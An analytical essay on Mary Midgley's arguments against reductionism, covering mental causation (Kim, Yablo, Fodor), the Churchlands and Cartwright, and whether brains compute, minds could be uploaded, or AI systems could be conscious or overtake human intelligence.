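Many reducers would agree but keep their position, because it does not depend on translation. Water is H₂O, but people talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that, and no analysis of what they meant would have revealed it. The philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, who argued in the 1950s that sensations are processes in the brain, denied that they were translating talk about sensations into talk about brains. They expected science to discover that the two are identical, as it had discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge.

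The American philosopher Jerry Fodor provided a better argument for Midgley's conclusion in 1974. People can pay each other with coins, cheques or strings of shells, which have nothing interesting in common physically. So an economic law about payments will not reduce to a law of physics, even though every payment is a physical event. The same is true of laws about prisons. Fodor's position is a form of non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything is physical but physics cannot replace the other sciences.

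Midgley could accept most of this. She denies that human beings consist of two kinds of stuff, and says her view involves no extravagant metaphysics. George's homecoming is a good answer to Atkins, who thinks no other enquiry can add anything to the deep scientific account. But it does not show that anything exists beyond the physical.

### Napoleon's decision and Einstein's brain

The British neuroscientist Colin Blakemore wrote in *The Mind Machine* (1988) that the human brain is "a machine which alone accounts for all our actions". On his account, even a decision about whom to marry or whether to commit a robbery is the latest effect in a series of causes stretching back to the first living things. Midgley focuses on the word "alone". Everyone agrees that people need working brains to act, but they usually explain an action without mentioning the brain.

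Midgley says that if Napoleon decides this afternoon to invade Russia, he will invade Russia and not Andorra. Somebody who wants to know why will start with the problem as Napoleon saw it, and may then turn to military or economic historians for what he missed. People ask about a brain tumour only when the reasoning seems crazy. Similarly, a neurologist may want to know whether Einstein's brain was unusual, but a neurologist who knew no physics could not learn relativity by examining it. Einstein had to explain his theory in public, to people whose brains were not like his.

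Later research fits this point about Einstein. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were hearing. But the researchers first had to scan each volunteer listening to about sixteen hours of other stories, whose words they already knew.

All this concerns how people *understand* an action, but Blakemore may have been talking about what causes it. An unbroken chain of physical causes could run through Napoleon's brain even if nobody could make sense of the invasion by studying it. Midgley also reads Blakemore harshly. He wrote that it makes no sense to distinguish *sharply* between conscious acts and those that come from reflexes or disease. She agrees that the boundary is blurred, but answers as if he had denied any difference, which would imply that Darwin might have written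 *The Origin of Species* in a series of spasms. She also quotes his sentence in two versions, with "conscious attention" in one and "conscious intention" in the other, and her reply depends on the word "intention".

Her remaining argument from evolution is that natural selection can only promote things that have effects, so conscious thought must have effects, since it has become normal and central in human life. She thinks its use is to produce well-judged action. She is arguing against epiphenomenalism, the theory that brain events cause conscious experiences but the experiences themselves cause nothing. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which makes a noise but does not drive the train.

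Midgley draws her conclusion too quickly here, because a useful trait can bring a useless one with it. The philosopher Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982 that a polar bear's warm coat helps it survive, and that a warm coat is bound to be heavy even though the weight does not help. Consciousness might likewise accompany any brain complicated enough to make plans. In the nineteenth century, the American psychologist William James had made a stronger argument that feelings have effects. He noticed that harmful things such as burns generally hurt, while beneficial things generally feel pleasant. If feelings had no effects, selection could not have favoured this match, and burns might just as well have felt pleasant.

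Even James's argument does not refute the view that pain is itself a process in the brain, because someone who holds that view can agree that pain has effects and that evolution favoured it. Blakemore may have held this view, since in the passage Midgley quotes he says that the brain creates consciousness but does not say that consciousness has no effects.

### What is left for the mind to do?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the hardest objection to Midgley's position, in work that she doesn't discuss. Suppose Napoleon signs the order to invade. His hand moves because his muscles contract, and they contract because of nerve signals that started in his brain. Kim assumes that physics is complete, in the sense that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so the movement doesn't need a non-physical cause. Napoleon's decision could be a second sufficient cause,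 as when two fatal bullets hit a man at the same moment, but it would be very odd if every deliberate action had two such causes. So either the decision is the same thing as something in the brain, or it has no effect on what his hand does.

Midgley accepts neither answer. She says that conscious thought is a cause in its own right, and also that it is a natural process with no separate soul behind it. But she never says whether a physicist could in principle explain the movement of Napoleon's hand without mentioning his thoughts, and Kim's argument depends on whether this is possible.

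Midgley might use her image of maps to reply that the decision and the brain event are one process seen from two sides. Kim would then ask which side causes the action. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she is singing have a meaning, but the meaning does not break the glass. Perhaps Napoleon's reasons likewise do not cause his hand to move.

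Stephen Yablo offered a better reply in 1992. He imagined a pigeon that had learned to peck at anything red and pecked at a scarlet patch. The patch being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too, so it is more accurate to say that she pecked because the patch was red. Similarly, Napoleon would still have ordered the invasion if his brain had been in a slightly different state, provided he had made the same decision. This suits Midgley, who says that the details of how a brain works usually do not matter so long as it works properly. Kim's supporters can answer that Yablo has found the best *explanation* of the pecking but has not shown what physically produces it.

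By 2005 Kim thought that beliefs and intentions could be reduced to their functions, but that the felt quality of experience could not, and so had no effects. On that view, the way a burn feels never causes anyone to pull a hand away. Midgley would surely have taken this as a reason to question his assumptions.

### The opponents and allies she left out

Clough complained that Midgley gives B. F. Skinner too much attention, although his approach no longer had much influence. She thought neuropsychology would have been a better example of reductionism, but found no mention of it or of the American philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. She also regretted the absence of John Dupré and Nancy Cartwright, two philosophers of science who were on Midgley's side.

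Midgley has a partial defence, since her chapter on action is largely about a neuroscientist and she says elsewhere that the behaviourists' preference for looking at people from outside has outlasted behaviourism. Chapter 4 mentions biologists who already wanted a less reductive approach, and its notes recommend books by Brian Goodwin and Steven Rose, although Clough also claimed that Midgley nowhere acknowledges such scientists.

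The book's omission of the Churchlands is more damaging. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a poor one, which has explained very little about sleep, memory or mental illness. He thought neuroscientists might replace it without ever translating it. Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things, without translating the word into their new theory. So a word may have no translation into physics because it belongs to a false theory.

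Midgley says briefly, but rightly, that the sentence about George is not amateur "folk-psychology". Calling a place a prison is not a guess about hidden causes, and no discovery about the brain could show that George had not been in one. Napoleon's decision is harder to defend in this way, because Churchland thinks people may be badly wrong about what happens when they decide something.

The work of Dupré and Cartwright would have helped Midgley. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), Dupré argued that there are many equally legitimate ways of sorting living things. For instance, botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family, and cooks have good reasons not to. Midgley's atlas analogy needs worked examples like this one.

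Midgley could have used Cartwright's work to answer Kim. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright discussed a banknote blowing about in a city square, an example from Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle. Physicists cannot predict where it will land, and she denied that they have good reason to think their laws settle the matter, because they have tested those laws mainly in laboratories and other carefully arranged conditions. If she is right, nobody has shown that physics is complete, which is a premise of Kim's argument that Midgley never directly attacks. Cartwright's critics reply that the banknote obeys the same laws as everything else and that its path is just too difficult to calculate.

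## What the argument says about computational minds and AI

### Computers in the book

Blakemore called the brain a machine without saying what kind. By 2003 most people who said this had a computer in mind. *The Myths We Live By* contains scattered remarks about computers but no chapter on them. Midgley notes that people casually say the brain is "just a computer made of meat", much as they might say soot is just carbon or penguins are just birds. She thinks they have forgotten that this is a metaphor. The phrase is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the American founders of artificial intelligence. Midgley doesn't mention him there, but two pages earlier she lists him among the "scientistic prophets" who expected the wrong kind of thing from science.

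Midgley returns to computers when she describes three pictures of reality that spread after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons and atomic power made the world seem to consist essentially of atoms. Genetics made living things seem to be vehicles for their genes, and computers made it seem that everything is really information. As an example of the last picture, she quotes the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who described a person as a program written for one kind of hardware, the human body.

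Midgley argues that information is an abstraction from the things it describes, because it consists of facts about them. A timetable, for example, contains facts about trains. Information is therefore not a third kind of stuff that could be added to mind and matter or replace them.

### Futures without bodies

Midgley gives more space to people who hoped to leave the body behind. Bernal complained in 1929 that the body was "a highly inefficient way of keeping his mind working", and expected that life in space would eventually do without organic material. The Princeton physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged a debt to Bernal, suggested that in ten billion years life might inhabit a cloud of interstellar dust or a sentient computer. Midgley pictures Dyson's descendants exchanging opinions in electronic form in an otherwise empty cosmos. She jokes that Reason has at last divorced the wife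 he has complained about since the eighteenth century, and she sees fear and hatred of the flesh in this vision.

Midgley mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec only in a long quotation from Gregory Stock's *Redesigning Humans* (2002), which favours genetic enhancement. Kurzweil predicted that people would connect their brains to machines until all their thinking had moved into the machines. Moravec predicted that computers as capable as human beings would work out how to build superhuman ones. Midgley mainly objects to Stock's statement that "we" are offering ourselves for transformation, when he is really offering our descendants. She also asks the Extropians, a group who wanted to redesign human motives, how they know they would still want to continue once their motives had changed.

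Midgley treats Bernal, Stock and Dyson as more alike than they were. Bernal at first proposed keeping the living brain in a cylinder that would supply it with blood. Stock doubted that people would merge with machines, and expected them to prefer changing their genes. Midgley says Dyson's project rests on the idea that minds are only a kind of software. But in *Time Without End* (1979), the paper she quotes, Dyson said nobody yet knew whether consciousness depends on a particular kind of matter or only on how matter is structured. He adopted the second view as a working hypothesis.

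### The argument behind the remarks

Midgley never assembles these remarks into an argument, but her history of clockwork suggests one. People invent an impressive device and begin to picture the world as that device. They forget that they chose the picture, and whatever it leaves out, such as a patient's own point of view, comes to look unreal. This happened with clockwork, so it may be happening again with computers. If so, the usefulness of computers is no reason to think that people are computers.

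The history of computing fits her account of images better than Spencer's career does. Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing based the abstract machine he described in 1936 on what such a person does with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches, and John von Neumann drew on their work when he set out the design of an electronic computer two years later. Psychologists then adopted the computer as a model of the mind, so a picture of human thinking that had helped shape the machine returned to psychology with more authority because the machine worked.

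But where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. For example, the heart is a pump, even if people find it easier to think of it that way once they have pumps.

*Are we computerised meat?*, a review in Times Higher Education, describes the view that Midgley rejects as reducing humans "to programmes running on computers made of meat". That phrase combines the claim that brains compute with the claim that a mind is software, which could in principle run on something else. Many people would add a third claim, that machines can do whatever minds do. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting either of the others.

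### Do brains literally compute?

*Myths we can't help living by* (The New Atlantis, 2016) starts from Midgley's remark that our dominant technology shapes our view of what is real. It goes on to say that the brain does not process information and is not a computer in any way, and that neuroscientists can hardly recognise the metaphor as a metaphor. Midgley doesn't go that far. She says that people learn something about the world from each new technology, and can rightly take models from it where they are useful.

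Next Big Idea Club's *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, which introduces a book by the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, says that the psychologist Robert Epstein asked a group of cognitive scientists to account for human behaviour without computational metaphors, and none could. This may show how strongly the metaphor influences their thinking, but geneticists could not explain inheritance without mentioning genes either, and nobody concludes from that that genes are a metaphor.

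Defenders of computationalism say that the brain literally computes. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015) argues that a system computes if its function is to transform states according to a rule that depends on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. An abacus and a telephone can therefore do the same sum. Nerve cells seem to qualify, because their effect on the next cell depends largely on when and how often the pulses arrive. Piccinini thinks that the brain computes in a way that is neither digital nor analogue, so showing that a brain is very unlike a laptop does not refute him.

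The fruit fly's brain, for example, seems to do vector addition literally, not just metaphorically. A fly in a crosswind travels in a different direction from the one it is facing. In 2021 Cheng Lyu, L. F. Abbott and Gaby Maimon described how cells in the fly's brain work out the direction of travel. Activity across a row of cells forms a wave whose height and position represent the length and direction of an arrow, or vector. The circuit adds several of these waves together, which amounts to adding the vectors.

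The American philosopher John Searle objected in 1990 that nothing is a computer in itself. He said that somebody with an ingenious enough system of labels could describe the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. David Chalmers and others replied that the labels must also fit what the system would have done if its input had been different. The fly's circuit meets this condition because a different wind would have produced a different sum, whereas the wall fails it because nobody can give it a different input.

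Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, makes the much broader claim in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that life itself is literally computational. He too appeals to von Neumann, who worked out in the 1940s that a self-reproducing machine would need instructions it could both follow and copy. Biologists later found that DNA provides such instructions in cells. This is impressive evidence that ideas about computation can reveal something about living things, but it doesn't show that living things are nothing more than computation.

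None of this conflicts with much that Midgley says. In her chapter on animal minds, she calls the machine model one possible way of thinking, with no special authority where it fails to give useful results. For the fly, it does give them. She objects mainly to the word "just", and her comparison with penguins supports her objection. Penguins really are birds, but somebody who knew only that would not expect them to swim. Similarly, brains may really compute, but a neuroscientist who had described every computation in Napoleon's brain would still need to learn some history to understand why he invaded Russia.

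### Could a mind move to other hardware?

Midgley has more to say against the claim that minds are software, but her point about information is not enough to defeat it. People who hold this view can say that a mind is a pattern that could occur in different materials, as the same tune can occur in air and in the groove of a record. They don't need to think of information as a kind of stuff. Midgley can hardly object to calling thought a pattern, because she does so herself when she compares it to an ocean current.

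In a passage that Midgley quotes, Dennett says that an algorithm, a procedure that follows fixed steps, has "substrate neutrality". Long division, for example, gives the same answer in pencil or in ink. This supports the case for computational minds only if minds are algorithms too, and that needs an argument. A computer model of the Gulf Stream may copy its pattern in great detail, but it will not carry any sewage, whereas a computer model of a pocket calculator really does calculate. The case therefore depends on whether having a mind is more like calculating or more like carrying sewage, and the answer may be different for doing arithmetic and for being in pain.

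The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is not like calculating. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he points out that engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines, but a brain has no clear line between what it does and what it is. He thinks consciousness depends on being alive, and that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path. In *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), his essay for general readers, he warns against mistaking the metaphor of the brain as a computer for the brain itself, which is very close to Midgley's complaint.

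Moravec and Chalmers have used a thought experiment that counts against Seth. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's nerve cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. She talks and behaves as before. If only living cells can support consciousness, hers must disappear at some point, or gradually fade, while she insists that nothing has changed. Seth doubts that such chips are possible, because nerve cells also have to keep themselves alive, which affects when they fire. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the replacement would work, but it doesn't prove that it couldn't.

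Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between the two sides in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2026). They accept that brains compute, but argue that the computation can't be separated from the brain's physical activity and its need to save energy, so it can't be extracted as a program. Their view would suit Midgley well because it lets neuroscientists keep their computational models while ruling out the transfer of minds to computers that Kurzweil envisions.

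Midgley's charge of dualism is strongest against the idea that a mind could move from a brain to a machine. If a machine copied the pattern of somebody's brain and left the brain unharmed, there would be two candidates for being that person, and the one still in the body would not feel that she had gone anywhere. Kurzweil's talk of thinking that "migrates" suggests that a single thing moves from one place to another, as a soul might. Midgley hints at this difficulty when she says that Dyson's successors would survive the end of the universe, "if you care to call it surviving". The charge doesn't work against someone who says only that a suitable machine could have a mind of its own, because that doesn't require anything to leave a body.

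She also complains that philosophers discussing mind and body rarely consider anything below the neck. This is a good objection to Bernal's cylinder, since hormones from elsewhere in the body affect mood. A computationalist could include the hormones in the program, but the program would then have to represent a whole living body and its surroundings, which makes the idea of a mind as a neat package of software much less attractive.

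### What a mathematical proof settles

Midgley compares the excitement of early AI research to the songs people sang in the 1950s, when they briefly believed in unlimited atomic power. She attributes the excitement partly to sincere faith and partly to the hope of attracting grants, and says that researchers had since scaled back many of their claims after hard experience. Her last point was reasonable in 2003 but is no longer true.

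In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem about when one product of factorials divides another, which the mathematician Paul Erdős and his colleagues had posed in the 1970s. They produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote the proof as ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

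The proof settles the question about factorials and shows that a machine can find a new proof, which once took a mathematician. Midgley has no argument against this, and her point about Einstein supports it, since other people could learn relativity without having a brain like his. By the same standard, a proof is good if other people can follow and check it, whatever produced it.

But the proof does not show that mathematicians' brains work the way the machine does, any more than an aeroplane shows that birds have propellers. It also does not show that the machine wanted to know the answer or was pleased to find it. Even if a machine could do everything people do, we would not know from that whether a person's mind could be moved into it.

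Midgley writes that "choice and thought cannot be separated from feeling and imagination", because all of them are aspects of a personality. The result challenges this claim. If the machine has no feelings, then at least one kind of thinking can go on without them. Midgley could reply that the machine isn't really thinking, but then she would need to say what is missing, and it can't be the ability to reason correctly. A better reply would be that the feelings were in the people. Erdős found the question interesting, and the machine had learned from the writings of generations of mathematicians who cared about such things. Her claim would then be about human beings and would not limit what machines can do.

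She also suggests that people believe more in a technological picture of the world when the technology is doing well, and less when it is doing badly. She says the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly weakened the myth of the atom. If she is right, more people will think of themselves as computers as AI improves. But whether brains compute does not depend on how well AI research is going.

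### Why animals are different

Midgley argues at length that many animals are conscious, and some of her reasons might seem to apply to machines. She relies on the zoologist Donald Griffin, who discussed birds such as plovers that pretend to be injured and lead predators away from their nests. Some scientists explained this as an accidental result of conflicting drives. Griffin thought it simpler to suppose that the bird has some idea of what it is doing than that it has a built-in program for every situation. Somebody could make the same argument about a chatbot, since it answers questions its designers never foresaw.

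This may be a good reason to think that a chatbot contains some working model of its subject, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the chatbot feels anything. Midgley bases her case for animals on the size of their brains as well as their clever behaviour. She regards consciousness as the normal function of a developed nervous system, which people and plovers have both inherited. A chatbot has no nervous system. It has also learned from a vast amount of writing by people who describe their feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it had feelings itself.

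Midgley also says that language makes little difference to whether we can recognize feeling in a creature. Nobody doubts that a baby can be miserable just because it can't say so. She was defending creatures that cannot speak, so her argument doesn't show that speech is worthless as evidence. But anyone who agrees with her about babies and monkeys already looks for signs of feeling other than words, and will not be convinced by words alone from a machine.

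### Midgley's later books

Midgley had written about these subjects before 2003. The bibliography in *The Works of Mary Midgley* (Kidd, 2015) includes *Science as Salvation* (1992), which deals with Bernal and Dyson more fully, and the collection *Utopias, Dolphins and Computers* (1996). She returned to the mind in *Are You an Illusion?* (2014). *Blaspheming against the prophets of scientism* (Harkness, 2014) quotes a passage in which Midgley says science frightens people because they associate it with "a certain anti-human attitude" and with the claim that it has disproved beliefs they need for ordinary life.

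One of her main targets in that book is Francis Crick, whose complaint about physicists she had quoted with approval in 2003. Crick also wrote that a person's joys, sorrows and sense of identity are no more than the behaviour of a vast number of nerve cells. Midgley objects to treating the self as an illusion, since an illusion has to deceive somebody. This is a good reply to people who deny that there is any self. But computationalists don't have to deny the self, because a running program is not an illusion.

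Midgley's *What Is Philosophy For?* (2018) discusses the "singularity", the moment when, according to Kurzweil and others, machines will overtake human intelligence and go on improving themselves. She doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone could measure and increase without limit. People are clever in different ways, and someone who is brilliant at chess may be foolish about money or cruel to his children.

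Midgley's warning against ranking people and machines on a single scale is sensible, but it is weaker as an argument that machines will not overtake people. A machine could become better than people at designing computers, and then at many other kinds of work, without anyone having to combine the results into a single score. Her doubt applies better to the hope that such a machine would also be wise, because skill at one kind of task does not guarantee good judgement about what is worth doing.
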